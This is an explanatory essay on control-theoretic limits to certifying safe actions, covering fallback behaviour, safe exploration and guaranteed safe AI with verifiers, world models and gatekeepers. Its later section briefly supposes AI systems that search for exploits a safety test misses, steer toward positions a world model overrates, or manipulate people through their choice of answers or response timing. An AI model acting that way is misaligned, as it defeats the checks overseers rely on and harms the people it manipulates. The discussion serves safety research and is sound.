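A controller can't learn something that changes unpredictably at every step. In the 1970s, Athans, Ku and Gershwin studied this case and found that if the growth of a system and the effect of its control are too random, no controller can keep the mean square of the state bounded. They called this the uncertainty threshold principle.

A short calculation gives the threshold. Let x′ = ax + bu, where a and b take new independent random values at each step, with means ā and b̄ and variances σ_a² and σ_b². With u = −kx, each step multiplies the mean square of x by

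(ā − kb̄)² + σ_a² + k²σ_b².

For the best choice of k, this is below 1 if

σ_a² + ā²σ_b²/(b̄² + σ_b²) < 1.

With ā = 1.2, b̄ = 1 and no randomness in the growth, a controller can succeed if the standard deviation of the control's effect is no higher than 1.5. If the growth has a standard deviation of 0.5, this limit falls to 1.04. If the growth has a standard deviation of 1 or more, no controller succeeds, even if the control's effect is known exactly.

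A bounded mean square is a weak promise. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a Gaussian distribution, the control pushes the wrong way about a quarter of the time. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, show how the limit changes with the strength of the promise. They consider a system that grows by a known factor a per step, while the effect B of its control is random:

x′ = a(x + Bu).

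The control capacity is the fastest rate, in bits per step, at which any controller can shrink the state when a = 1. A system with a larger a is controllable if its capacity exceeds log₂|a|, and not if its capacity is below this. For a bound on the average of |x|^η, the capacity is the largest value over all numbers d of

−(1/η) log₂ E[|1 + Bd|^η],

where E stands for the average. For η = 2 and a B with mean μ and variance σ², this is ½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²), which agrees with the uncertainty threshold principle when only the control's effect is random.

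Suppose B is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5. The largest growth factor a then depends on what the controller has to guarantee.

| Guarantee | Capacity | Largest growth factor a |
|---|---|---|
| The state stays within a fixed bound for certain | 1 bit | 2 |
| The mean square stays bounded | 1.85 bits | 3.6 |
| For any chosen probability below 1, the state stays within some bound with that probability | 2.59 bits | 6.0 |

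The first row is easy to check. The controller uses u = −x, which leaves (1 − B)x. This is at most half of x, so the state stays bounded if a is at most 2. For a range of effects from b₁ to b₂ that excludes zero, the general limit on a is |b₂ + b₁|/|b₂ − b₁|. (One of Ranade and Sahai's theorems prints this fraction upside down, but the lemma behind it has it the right way round.)

With a = 3, a worst-case method would correctly find no certifiable controller in this example, while a method that requires only a bounded mean square would find one. When a is above 6.0, no controller can meet even the weakest guarantee. Ranade and Sahai prove, under mild conditions on the distribution of B, that the probability of leaving any fixed bound then approaches 1 whatever the controller does.

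The choice of distribution can also change the answer. If B is Gaussian, it has no largest or smallest value, and the capacity for a guarantee that holds with certainty is zero, so no growing system can be certified in that sense, however small the variance. An engineer who knows the actuator has physical limits should put them in the model.

Better information raises the limits. If a sensor reported before each command whether B would be above or below 1, the controller could adjust its push. The worst case would then be a B between 0.5 and 1, and the first limit would rise from 2 to 3.

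All these formulas assume a single state variable, independent values of B from a known distribution, and no limit on the size of the control. The basic version also assumes no outside disturbance and exact measurement of the state, although Ranade and Sahai extend it to Gaussian disturbances and measurement noise.

### Bracketing the true limit

For most machines, nobody has a formula for the exact limit, but an engineer can bound it from above and below. The limit is at least as large as any error that a controller's valid certificate covers, and no larger than any error at which every controller provably fails.

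Suppose the vehicle from the start of the section can steer by 1.2 cm per step. Each row in the table adds one piece of evidence about the largest error the vehicle can withstand forever.

| Evidence | What it proves | Where the limit must lie |
|---|---|---|
| Steering back by 0.4 times the deviation | Safe for errors up to 0.6 cm | 0.6 cm or more |
| The eigenvalue bound of Trodden and colleagues | No controller above 1.0 cm | 0.6 to 1.0 cm |
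| Steering back by 0.7 times the deviation | Safe for errors up to 0.86 cm | 0.86 to 1.0 cm |
| Steering back by 1.2 times the deviation | Safe for errors up to 1.0 cm | Exactly 1.0 cm |

If the error is 0.8 cm, the first rule has no certifiable action. The engineer knows from the second row that a better rule might exist, and the third row gives one. If the error is 1.5 cm, the engineer can stop searching after the second row. The vehicle then needs at least 1.8 cm of steering per step, a flatter floor, or a more accurate model.

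There can be a gap between the conditions known to allow a controller and those known to rule one out. Guo describes a system that runs continuously while its controller measures and corrects it only once every h seconds. The engineer knows only that the unknown dynamics push the state away at a rate of at most L times its size, plus a constant. A stabilizing controller exists if Lh is below log 4, or about 1.39, and none exists if Lh is above 7.53. For L = 2 per second, this means measuring at intervals shorter than about 0.69 seconds is enough, while intervals longer than about 3.8 seconds are too long. Guo's survey leaves open whether a controller exists for the range in between.

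A failed search for a controller doesn't establish an upper limit, because the search may have covered only one kind of rule. Simulations without an accident don't establish a lower limit either, because they may have missed the worst errors. Both proofs must also use the same safe set, the same possible errors and the same information for the controller. For example, a proof that a robot can't cross a crowd that ignores it doesn't set an upper limit on what the robot can do in a crowd that makes room.

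## What a system can do when no action can be certified

A machine with no certifiable action still does something. It may switch off its motors, repeat its last command or apply its brakes, and any of these can cause an accident. The engineer therefore has to certify the default action too.

Suppose the corridor vehicle is 10 cm off centre, on the floor that multiplies its distance from the centre by 1.2 at each step. If its motors switch off, it rolls into the wall at step 13, even without model error. If its brakes lock the wheels, it stays where it is. An instruction to stop can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on how the vehicle carries it out.

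A parked vehicle is fairly easy to certify, because its position no longer changes and prediction errors can't accumulate. An aircraft in flight can't park, so its default has to be a manoeuvre, such as circling at a fixed height, that stays within its limits under every allowed disturbance. Circling uses fuel, so the certificate eventually expires unless the plan ends with a landing.

A stopped vehicle can still be a hazard. On 20 December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections. Other cars had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could cause obstructions in an earthquake, flood or fire. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi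 Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Requiring this proof would amount to certifying the cars' default behaviour.

Howard (2025) notes in *The Irrational Machine* that prolonged inaction can also permit harm. He calls it paralysis when a robot keeps planning without taking a step, and one cause he lists is a collision margin so conservative that it rules out every first step.

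### A planner that rejected standing still

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) presents a planner for robots whose exact position is uncertain. The planner represents the robot's possible positions with 500 guesses. It builds a tree of future actions and observations, and removes any action that leads to a point in the tree where less than a fraction δ of the guesses are outside the obstacles.

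In one test, a simulated robot had to find its way past many tiny obstacles while working out its own position and that of a landmark. It could move in eight directions or stand still, and δ was 0.8. At one node in the tree, the planner removed every action as unsafe, ending with standing still.

The cause was how the planner updated the guesses. Suppose 90 of the 500 guesses are inside obstacles, so 82% are safe. The robot stands still and takes a measurement, and the planner redraws the guesses to match it. If 105 are now inside obstacles, only 79% are safe and standing still fails the test, although the robot hasn't moved.

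Zhitnikov and Indelman correct this by discarding the unsafe guesses before each new action, because a robot that is still working can't have crashed. If the robot then stands still, all the remaining guesses stay outside the obstacles. The correction is reasonable if a collision would disable the robot or at least be obvious, and if the obstacles don't move. If the robot can damage something without detecting it, the correction would make the planner underestimate the risk.

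Elsewhere they write that their method always has a feasible action because the robot can choose to do nothing, but that is true only if doing nothing passes the safety test.

Even with the correction, the robot collided in 18 of 50 runs. This is consistent with the setting of 0.8, which applies to each step rather than the whole run.

The choice of noise model can also leave no certifiable action. The planner removes an action as soon as one sampled outcome fails the test. If δ is 1 and the noise is Gaussian, which is unbounded, every movement will eventually fail given enough samples. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore limit the noise to a maximum value, on the grounds that a robot can't teleport.

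### Following the last certified plan

Predictive controllers often have a better default than an immediate stop. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a safety filter that lets a command through only if it can find a plan that starts with that command. The plan must meet the constraints for N steps and end in a terminal safe set, where a known controller keeps the machine safe. The rest of the plan is a backup the system can follow if the filter can't certify a later command.

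Suppose N is 5 and the filter finds a plan at step 10 but not at step 11. Four steps of the old plan remain, so a four-step plan to the terminal set still exists, and the filter switches to this shorter horizon. If it keeps failing to find five-step plans, it uses plans of three, two and then one step. At step 15 the machine is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

Some controllers, like the tube designs described earlier, never need the shorter plans because one feasible plan guarantees another at the next step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues prove it for their controller in the same way in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011), by extending the old plan with a step that stays in the terminal set.

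According to *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), this property doesn't depend on the cost function or the proposed command. It therefore holds even when a badly trained learning algorithm proposes the commands.

A system that switches to a backup plan keeps the original guarantee but gives up the task, at least temporarily. This requires an initial plan, and Aswani and colleagues point out that the terminal set can be empty, in which case no such plan exists and their theorem does not apply.

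Whether the old plan is still valid depends on why the search failed. If the computer just can't extend the plan, it is still valid. But if a wheel has slipped further than the error bound allows, its proof no longer holds either, because the proof used the same bound.

### Relaxing the constraints

After such a slip, the machine may be in a state from which no plan meets all the constraints. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) says this can happen in practice because of an unsuitable starting state or an outside disturbance that the model omits. A common remedy is to let the plan violate the constraints by an amount called slack, and penalise slack so that the controller uses as little as possible.

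With the 1.1 m error in the two-metre corridor, the predicted position z has to be at least 1.1 m and at most 0.9 m from the left wall. Slack of ξ changes this to

z ≥ 1.1 − ξ and z ≤ 0.9 + ξ.

The smallest slack that works is 0.1 m, with z = 1. The controller therefore steers toward the centre line, and the real position can be at most 0.1 m past either wall.

This is still a guarantee, but of a weaker claim. For a vehicle between solid walls, it allows a crash, but for the chemical reactor with a 117 °C limit, a similar certificate might allow a brief rise to 117.5 °C, which could be harmless. Slack is therefore most useful for limits that already include some reserve.

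*Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) describes a two-stage version. The controller first finds the smallest slack needed, then chooses the command closest to the proposed one that needs no more slack than that. When the constraints can be met in full, the slack is zero and the result is the same as without slack. According to the paper, however, it is unclear whether this simple version ever brings the machine back to states where it needs no slack.

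Suppose a vehicle is 10 cm outside its permitted zone and a pillar blocks the direct way back. Staying put for five steps adds up to 50 cm of violation. Driving around the pillar puts the vehicle 30, 50, 30, 10 and 0 cm from the zone, which adds up to 120 cm. A controller that minimises the total over five steps therefore keeps the vehicle where it is, and makes the same choice at every later step. *Predictive control barrier functions* replaces the first stage with a different optimisation problem that guarantees a return, although another unexpected push could still undo it.

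### Accepting more risk

Raising the tolerated risk can bring back certifiable actions without changing the model. Zhitnikov and Indelman show this in a simulated game where a robot must push a puck into a goal while keeping itself and the puck out of a forbidden area. They played 20 games for each value of δ.

| Required probability of safety δ | Games without a collision | Games in which the puck reached the goal |
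|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering δ from 1 to 0.7 raised the success rate from 0 to 80%. Lowering it again to 0.3 reduced safety by another 40 percentage points and raised success by only 5. At δ = 0.7, more games succeeded than were free of collisions, so at least one game in ten reached the goal despite a collision. No collisions occurred at δ = 1, but with only 20 games, the rule of three implies that the risk could still be as high as about 15% per game.

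Setting δ also does not remove the need to check what the planner tests. In these games, the planner tested its guesses both before and after each simulated observation. When it tested them only afterward, with δ still at 1, only 20% of games were free of collisions. A planner simulates only a few of the possible observations, and the test before the observation covers all of them on average.

An engineer can also weaken the specification, for example by letting a padded vehicle touch a wall at walking pace. In both cases, the new proof can be as rigorous as the old one. But no proof can establish that 70% is good enough or that a gentle bump is acceptable, so somebody has to take responsibility for that judgement.

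### Restricting operation

A model that is too inaccurate in general may be accurate enough under some conditions. The simplest filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger describe requires every plan to stay within the states and inputs for which the model is exact. This keeps the guarantee, but the machine can't operate outside those states and inputs.

For the corridor vehicle, the restriction could be a speed limit. Suppose the vehicle's error is 0.3 m for every metre per second of speed. At 3.7 m/s the error is about 1.1 m and no position is certifiable. At 2 m/s it is 0.6 m, which leaves a certifiable band 0.8 m wide.

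The machine must be able to enter the permitted conditions safely and recognise when it is about to leave them. For example, if a speed limit starts at the next corner, the vehicle must be able to slow to that limit before it gets there.

Waymo restricted operation during the outage by pausing its service. The company says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

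### Handing over to a person

The machine can ask a person for help, since a person may know something the model leaves out or be able to act where the machine can't. Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on this when it defers to its mentor. But the machine needs a safe way to wait for the answer. It also needs a working connection, and Axios reports that the San Francisco outage affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

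Waymo says its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed responses, which in some cases added to the congestion.

Suppose five people answer requests from a fleet of 500 cars, and each person can answer 120 an hour, or 600 in all. If each car sends one request per hour of driving, they can keep up. If an outage raises this to six, the queue grows until only 100 cars are driving, because those 100 cars send 600 requests an hour, the most the five people can answer. The other 400 cars wait an average of 40 minutes each.

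Staffing for the average number of requests is not enough, because a single gap in the model can leave every car needing help at once.

Waymo introduced the checks out of caution in its early deployment. After the outage, it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". Fewer requests would shorten the queue, but whether this is safe depends on how often the checks prevent a mistake. Waymo gives no figure for that in its account.

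### Gathering data without a place to start

Data can shrink the margin and so restore certifiable actions, but only if the engineer uses it to recalculate the error bound. Aswani and colleagues deliberately keep this bound fixed. Their controller uses a learned model to choose efficient actions and a separate model with the fixed bound to keep them safe. Poor data therefore can't endanger the machine, but the set of actions certified as safe doesn't grow however good the data is.

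Methods that do update the bound face a deadlock, because the machine needs data to certify an action but has to act to collect data. SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a machine through experiments, avoids the deadlock by starting with a seed, a set of settings already known to be safe.

As *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) explains, SafeOpt then calculates upper and lower confidence bounds on each safety-related quantity and counts a setting as safe if the lower bounds meet the requirements. Among the safe settings, it looks for potential maximisers, which may give the best performance, and potential expanders, where a measurement may add new settings to the safe set.

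Suppose an engineer wants to find out how fast the corridor vehicle can safely go. At a speed of v metres per second, its smallest distance from a wall during a test run is 40 − 10v² centimetres, so the true limit is 2 m/s. The engineer doesn't know this formula, only that 1 m/s is safe, that the distance changes by at most 50 cm for each 1 m/s change in speed, and that her measurements are accurate to 2 cm.

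The run at 1 m/s gives a distance of 30 cm, so the real distance is at least 28 cm. Using up those 28 cm would take a speed increase of at least 28/50 = 0.56 m/s, so she can certify speeds up to 1.56 m/s and test that speed next.

| Run | Speed tested | Measured distance | Highest speed certified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m/s | 30.0 cm | 1.56 m/s |
| 2 | 1.56 m/s | 15.7 cm | 1.83 m/s |
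| 3 | 1.83 m/s | 6.4 cm | 1.92 m/s |
| 4 | 1.92 m/s | 3.1 cm | 1.94 m/s |

The certified speed levels off at 1.95 m/s. At that speed the distance is 2 cm, all of which could be measurement error.

If the seed had been 1.95 m/s, the set would not have grown, even towards lower, safer speeds. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) likewise warns that with a poor seed and cautious settings, the search may never get beyond its initial region. The search can reach only settings connected to the seed by a chain of safe steps. If the vehicle shook dangerously between 2.0 and 2.4 m/s but ran smoothly at 2.5, the engineer would never discover that 2.5 was safe.

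The assumptions also have to be right. If she had written 20 cm instead of 50, the first run would have certified speeds up to 2.4 m/s, well above the true limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) shows that invalid uncertainty bounds can put unsafe settings in the safe set. It offers an alternative that, like this example, uses limits on the slope and the measurement error.

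The version of SafeOpt in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) keeps only the values that every confidence interval so far allows, so the safe set never shrinks. Later, less certain estimates therefore can't undo progress, but a setting certified by mistake also stays in the set.

A machine that explores a building also has to travel to its next measurement. The algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps a pessimistic set of certified states and an optimistic set of states that may be safe. It picks the most uncertain state from which the certified set might grow, and takes the shortest path there within the certified set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds only states from which the robot can safely return to its existing set, which keeps it out of dead ends.

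In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask how far this kind of exploration can go. Their model lists every state that might follow each action. Their feasible zone contains the state-action pairs from which the machine can stay safe whichever of those states occurs. As in flight, the machine can't escape danger by stopping the experiment.

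Data from inside the zone rule out some of the listed states, which can enlarge the zone and let the system collect more data. Yang and colleagues prove that their method repeats this until neither the zone nor the model can improve. In simulated control tasks, the method reached that point within a few rounds and never violated a constraint. They also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it give information about the dynamics outside, which requires an assumption of continuity such as the engineer's 50 cm.

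An empty zone of certified actions yields no data, so the model doesn't improve and the zone stays empty. Newer algorithms don't remove this problem. For example, the safety theorem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) also assumes a non-empty seed.

The seed therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier records, a human driver or a test site with padded walls. In Castañeda and colleagues' simulation it came from a failed run, but that isn't an option on a road. It is better to collect data while certifiable actions remain, as Lederer and colleagues' event-triggered method does.

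### An order of responses for a wet floor

Suppose the vehicle is driving along the two-metre corridor at 3 m/s, with an error of up to 0.9 m, when its camera detects a wet patch ahead. On a wet floor, its error doubles to up to 0.6 m for every metre per second, or 1.8 m at 3 m/s, so no position on the patch is certifiable. The following order works for this vehicle.

1. **Follow the backup plan.** If the brakes take off 1 m/s every second, the vehicle needs 4.5 m to stop. If the patch is further away than that, it can stop on the dry floor, where its certificate still applies.
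2. **Restrict the speed.** At 1.5 m/s, the error on the patch is 0.9 m, the same as at 3 m/s on the dry floor. The vehicle can cross at that speed.
3. **Gather data if the wet-floor figure is in doubt.** At 0.1 m/s, even an error of 10 m for every metre per second would fit between the walls. A very rough bound is therefore enough to provide a seed, and the vehicle can work its way up from there.
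4. **Ask a person.** The vehicle stays parked while somebody mops the floor or pushes it across.
5. **Accept a higher risk or a weaker specification.** The person responsible for the vehicle should make this decision, not the planner.

The first three responses keep the original guarantee if the error bounds are right. In the fourth, the waiting is certified, but what the person does usually isn't. The fifth can give a valid certificate for a weaker claim, though choosing that claim is a matter of judgement.

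If the vehicle notices the water only when it is already sliding at 3 m/s, the first response can no longer be certified, because the backup plan assumed a dry floor. The controller could use slack, but it would need at least 0.8 m, and a guarantee that the vehicle will end up no more than 0.8 m past either wall is useless in a corridor. Braking and steering for the centre line is probably still the best action, and the engineer has to make that judgement in advance.

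An aircraft can't park while it searches for a new plan, so its certified plan has to include a place to land before the aircraft enters conditions where that search may fail.

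## What the limit means for guaranteed safe AI

The vehicle, the reactor and the aircraft each have a few variables and limits that an engineer can write down. Dalrymple and colleagues want certificates for AI systems with much broader abilities, such as systems that write software, diagnose diseases or plan climate interventions. Under their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, such a system submits each output to a verifier, and the output takes effect only if the verifier can show that the output meets the safety specification in the world model.

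### What the proposal asks of the world model

In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Returning a set lets the modeller leave some things unspecified. The specification gives every pair of AI policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes which values are possible. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range.

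Suppose the value is the probability that an electricity grid keeps its frequency within limits for a day, and the operator requires at least 99.99%. If the verifier returns a range from 99.995% to 100%, the AI system that controls the grid passes. If the modeller knows so little about demand that the model allows any level of it, the verifier may return a range from 0 to 100%, which is correct but makes the certificate vacuous.

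The set of distributions can account for model mismatch. If it contains the real distribution at every step, the guarantee carries over to the real grid, for the same reason that a margin works in the corridor. But the formal definition doesn't include this condition, so a system with a badly wrong world model can satisfy the definition. The condition appears only in the informal definition, where Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively overapproximate them, which means allowing everything that can really happen and possibly more. Beyond the feasibility limit, no action passes under any model that allows enough to be sound.

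"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at level 4 somebody has proved that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. At level 5 there is no world model, and the specification has to hold in every possible world. This removes model error, but it is also the largest possible margin. The only claims left to certify are about the system's own outputs, for example that a program never returns a negative number.

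People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the specification against the whole set. This is sound if the set is complete, but the same kind of caution makes a robot freeze in a dense crowd.

Besides the reply discussed earlier, that a model can include its own uncertainty, they have two other replies to the worry that the world is too complex. One is that the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world that well, accurate world models must be possible. This may be right about prediction, but a certificate also needs a proven bound on the error. A cyberattack plan is dangerous even if it works only one time in five, but a world model that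 is right that rarely can't support a certificate.

The other reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is hard to dispute and is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still leave no certifiable action.

### Exploits and harmless code

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that caution can't replace knowledge. Suppose an AI system writes programs, some of which may contain a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the makers of the targeted software. A cautious world model that can't tell these programs from harmless ones has to treat every program as a possible attack, so no code can run. The critic thought a model that could tell them apart would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system itself.

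Changing the margin doesn't help if the model can't tell harmful programs from harmless ones. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains an exploit and the tolerated risk is one in 10,000 per program. The model assigns every program a risk of one in 1,000, so the verifier rejects them all, including the 999 in 1,000 that are harmless. Raising the tolerated risk to one in 1,000 lets them all run, including those with exploits.

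A test that catches slightly more than 90% of exploits and passes all harmless code reduces the risk among the programs that pass to below one in 10,000. But the test has to catch that share of the exploits this particular system writes. A system that searches for exploits the test misses could reduce that share to nearly zero.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay that defends the approach, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, describes a way to avoid having to recognise exploits. The AI system has to deliver every solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a gatekeeper checks the proof. Checking is simple and takes little compute. Code without a valid proof doesn't run, even if it is harmless. Some code can still run, because the system can write programs that are easy to prove safe.

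How much this achieves depends on the specification. Requiring a proof that a program never opens a network connection rules out attacks on other computers, but it also rules out every program that needs the network. If the program may use the network, the proof has to cover what its messages do to the software that receives them. A zero-day is a flaw in that software, so a proof based on a model that omits the flaw would certify the attack.

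The same critic also doubted methods that keep many world models and act only if all of them predict safety, because with a million models there might never be an action that all of them predict to be safe. A defender of the proposal replied that models can differ on almost everything and still give the same answer on the point that matters. For a randomly chosen building, each possible floor plan might have a probability of at most one in a million, but nearly all the plausible plans include a door and a roof.

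So the number of models matters less than how often they wrongly predict the specified outcome. Suppose each of a million models has an independent chance of one in a million of wrongly predicting harm from a given safe action. About 37% of safe actions then pass all the models. If each model's chance of error is one in 100,000, fewer than one safe action in 20,000 passes. Real models learn from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes, which would let more actions through. But plausible models are most likely to disagree about unfamiliar actions, and as in the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, a single model that predicts harm can be enough to block an action.

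### Predicting only what the specification mentions

The defender's main reply to the critic was that a world model only has to predict the variables in the specification, for the outputs the AI system might produce. It doesn't have to predict the world as well as the system does. Engineers can already prove a cryptographic protocol secure, under certain assumptions, without modelling the people who use it, and can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. A rule such as "the AI never tampers with this sensor" might need a similarly small model.

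The defender gave drug toxicity as a more ambitious example. A sufficiently detailed model of the human body could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, even if the model lacks much of the information that the AI system designing the drugs has. No such model exists yet, but the defender thought AI tools might help people build one fairly soon. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict toxicity, which also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

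The critic replied that the specified variables can depend on anything else in the world, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. For example, whether a tablet harms a patient depends on what other medicines the patient takes, whether the patient drinks alcohol, and whether the pharmacist reads the label correctly.

Both sides have a point, because the examples differ in how the rest of the world affects the specified variable. Everything that happens underground affects the bridge through the shaking of its foundations, so the engineer can set a maximum for the shaking and ignore its causes. This maximum plays the same role as the bound on the disturbance in a control problem. The protocol has a comparable limit, an assumption about how much an attacker can compute. For a drug, the concentration in the blood might be a partial bottleneck of this kind. Nobody has found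 one for advice, because its effects depend on what the reader decides to do. The reply therefore works for some specifications and fails for others, and an engineer has to look for the bottleneck in each case.

The defender also used chess to argue that a model of an environment can be much simpler than a policy for acting in it. The rules of chess are easier to learn than good play. An engineer could train a model on the rules, estimate how often it is wrong, and then prove that a chess program can't lose within n moves under that model.

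The estimate is an average. If the model is wrong about one position in 1,000, a game of 40 randomly drawn positions would include an error about 4% of the time. But a chess program that prefers positions where the model overrates its chances could reach such a position in every game. The defender acknowledged this risk and suggested switching the program off as soon as observations contradict the model. Switching off a chess program loses at most one game, but a system that runs a power grid needs a safe default action before it can be switched off.

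### Sound but not exact

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be true without being exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The modeller can therefore widen each claim until it is safely true, but this enlarges the margin.

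For example, the essay proposes a test for whether a virus is dangerous. For every protein of the virus and every protein on the surface of human cells, a program models whether the pair could let the virus into the cell. If no pair can, the virus can't infect anyone. With 10 viral proteins and, say, 3,000 surface proteins, this takes 30,000 small calculations, each covering a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The test is cruder than simulating the whole body molecule by molecule, which critics had said the prediction would require.

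The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. A refined version would clear a suspicious sequence if scientists have an antibody that neutralises it, but according to the essay, building such a system is beyond current capabilities. Omohundro's comment describes a simpler safeguard for machines that make DNA, which is to allow only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The engineer then only has to prove that the machine refuses all others. This requires no world model of the body, but the board has to judge which sequences are safe, and new ones have to wait for its approval.

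The essay uses a similar restriction against an AI system that manipulates people through its choice of answers. If the verifier requires a proof that a solution is the only correct one, the system can either give that solution or decline, so it communicates at most one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, its choice among them could carry 10 bits.

A commenter turned this into an overapproximation of human psychology that treats people as safe from any manipulative message of fewer than N bits. If N were 1,000, a person could receive one bit a day from the system for about two years and nine months. This safe set is simple, but it needs a good value for N to be sound. The commenter added that nobody knows one, and that the time the system takes to answer could carry further information.

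Another objection to guaranteed safe AI is that its guarantees may cover only short periods. The essay's answer is the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler baseline controller. At each step, the verifier checks whether the baseline could still bring the system back to safety if the advanced controller ran for two more steps. If not, the baseline takes over. This is close to the safety filter with a backup plan from the previous section, and it likewise depends on having a region from which the baseline provably recovers. A grid's conventional controllers might provide one, but no baseline controller can reverse the harm once an AI system has leaked a password or persuaded somebody to send money.

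The essay also counts some guarantees that are weaker than a margin, such as estimates that approach a valid upper bound on risk as the computer does more work. The essay acknowledges that the estimate may still be too low at any moment, so an engineer can't safely compare it with the tolerated risk without a separate bound on how far it is from that upper bound.

A commenter who had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be non-vacuous. The commenter also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but near-future general AI to show that it is important. This second point is serious because certifying a reactor is little evidence that anyone can certify a general-purpose assistant, and the assistant is what makes the guarantees seem urgent.

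Monitoring a system while it runs can still be useful when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the error bound and a monitor can reveal that the bound is wrong, for example when a wheel slips further than the model allows. The same commenter's view that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is therefore less convincing.

The essay limits the approach to domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids, supply chains and research processes. It describes the approach as a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work is suitable. The essay says only that there are more suitable domains than one might think, and gives no estimate.

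### What current methods can assure

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities in *The Singapore Consensus* after an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They concluded that, with current models and methods, quantitative and formal verification can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI. They hoped that further work would change this. Dalrymple contributed, so the conclusion doesn't come only from sceptics of guaranteed safe AI.

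Song and colleagues similarly judge that verifiable world models, which describe how an AI system affects its surroundings, are still hard to build but could allow precise reasoning about the system's effects. They also expect that better measurement of AI risks would reduce the need for large safety margins. The document records expert opinion and contains no new experiments.

More recent work on verifiable world models describes much the same gap. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, finds that current ways of combining learning with verification need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. These assumptions don't hold in open-ended settings. Estimates of how far a learned model differs from its environment are conservative, and they often assume that the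 agent keeps visiting the same places.

Delgrange illustrates this with a warehouse delivery robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and an error estimate based on the corridor does not account for them. Delgrange proposes updating the estimate during operation, treating the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data, and using the local error to set how far ahead the robot plans.

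Safe policy improvement, one of the methods Delgrange wants to build on, changes what the verifier has to prove. The agent keeps every world model that fits its data and replaces its current policy only if the new one is an improvement under all of them. If no new policy qualifies, the agent keeps the old one, so it always has a policy to follow. But the guarantee is only relative to the old policy, so if that policy hits a forklift once a year, the new one might too. The method also needs a lot of data, and so far it works mainly in small problems whose states a program can list in a table. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't report tests of the combined system.

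Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the largest attempt to test these ideas in practice. Before it changed course, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI can do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought that many of the capabilities he wanted would soon exist anyway. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, the current director, reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went to an open-source toolkit that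 AI agents can use to write and check proofs. Ammann also considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

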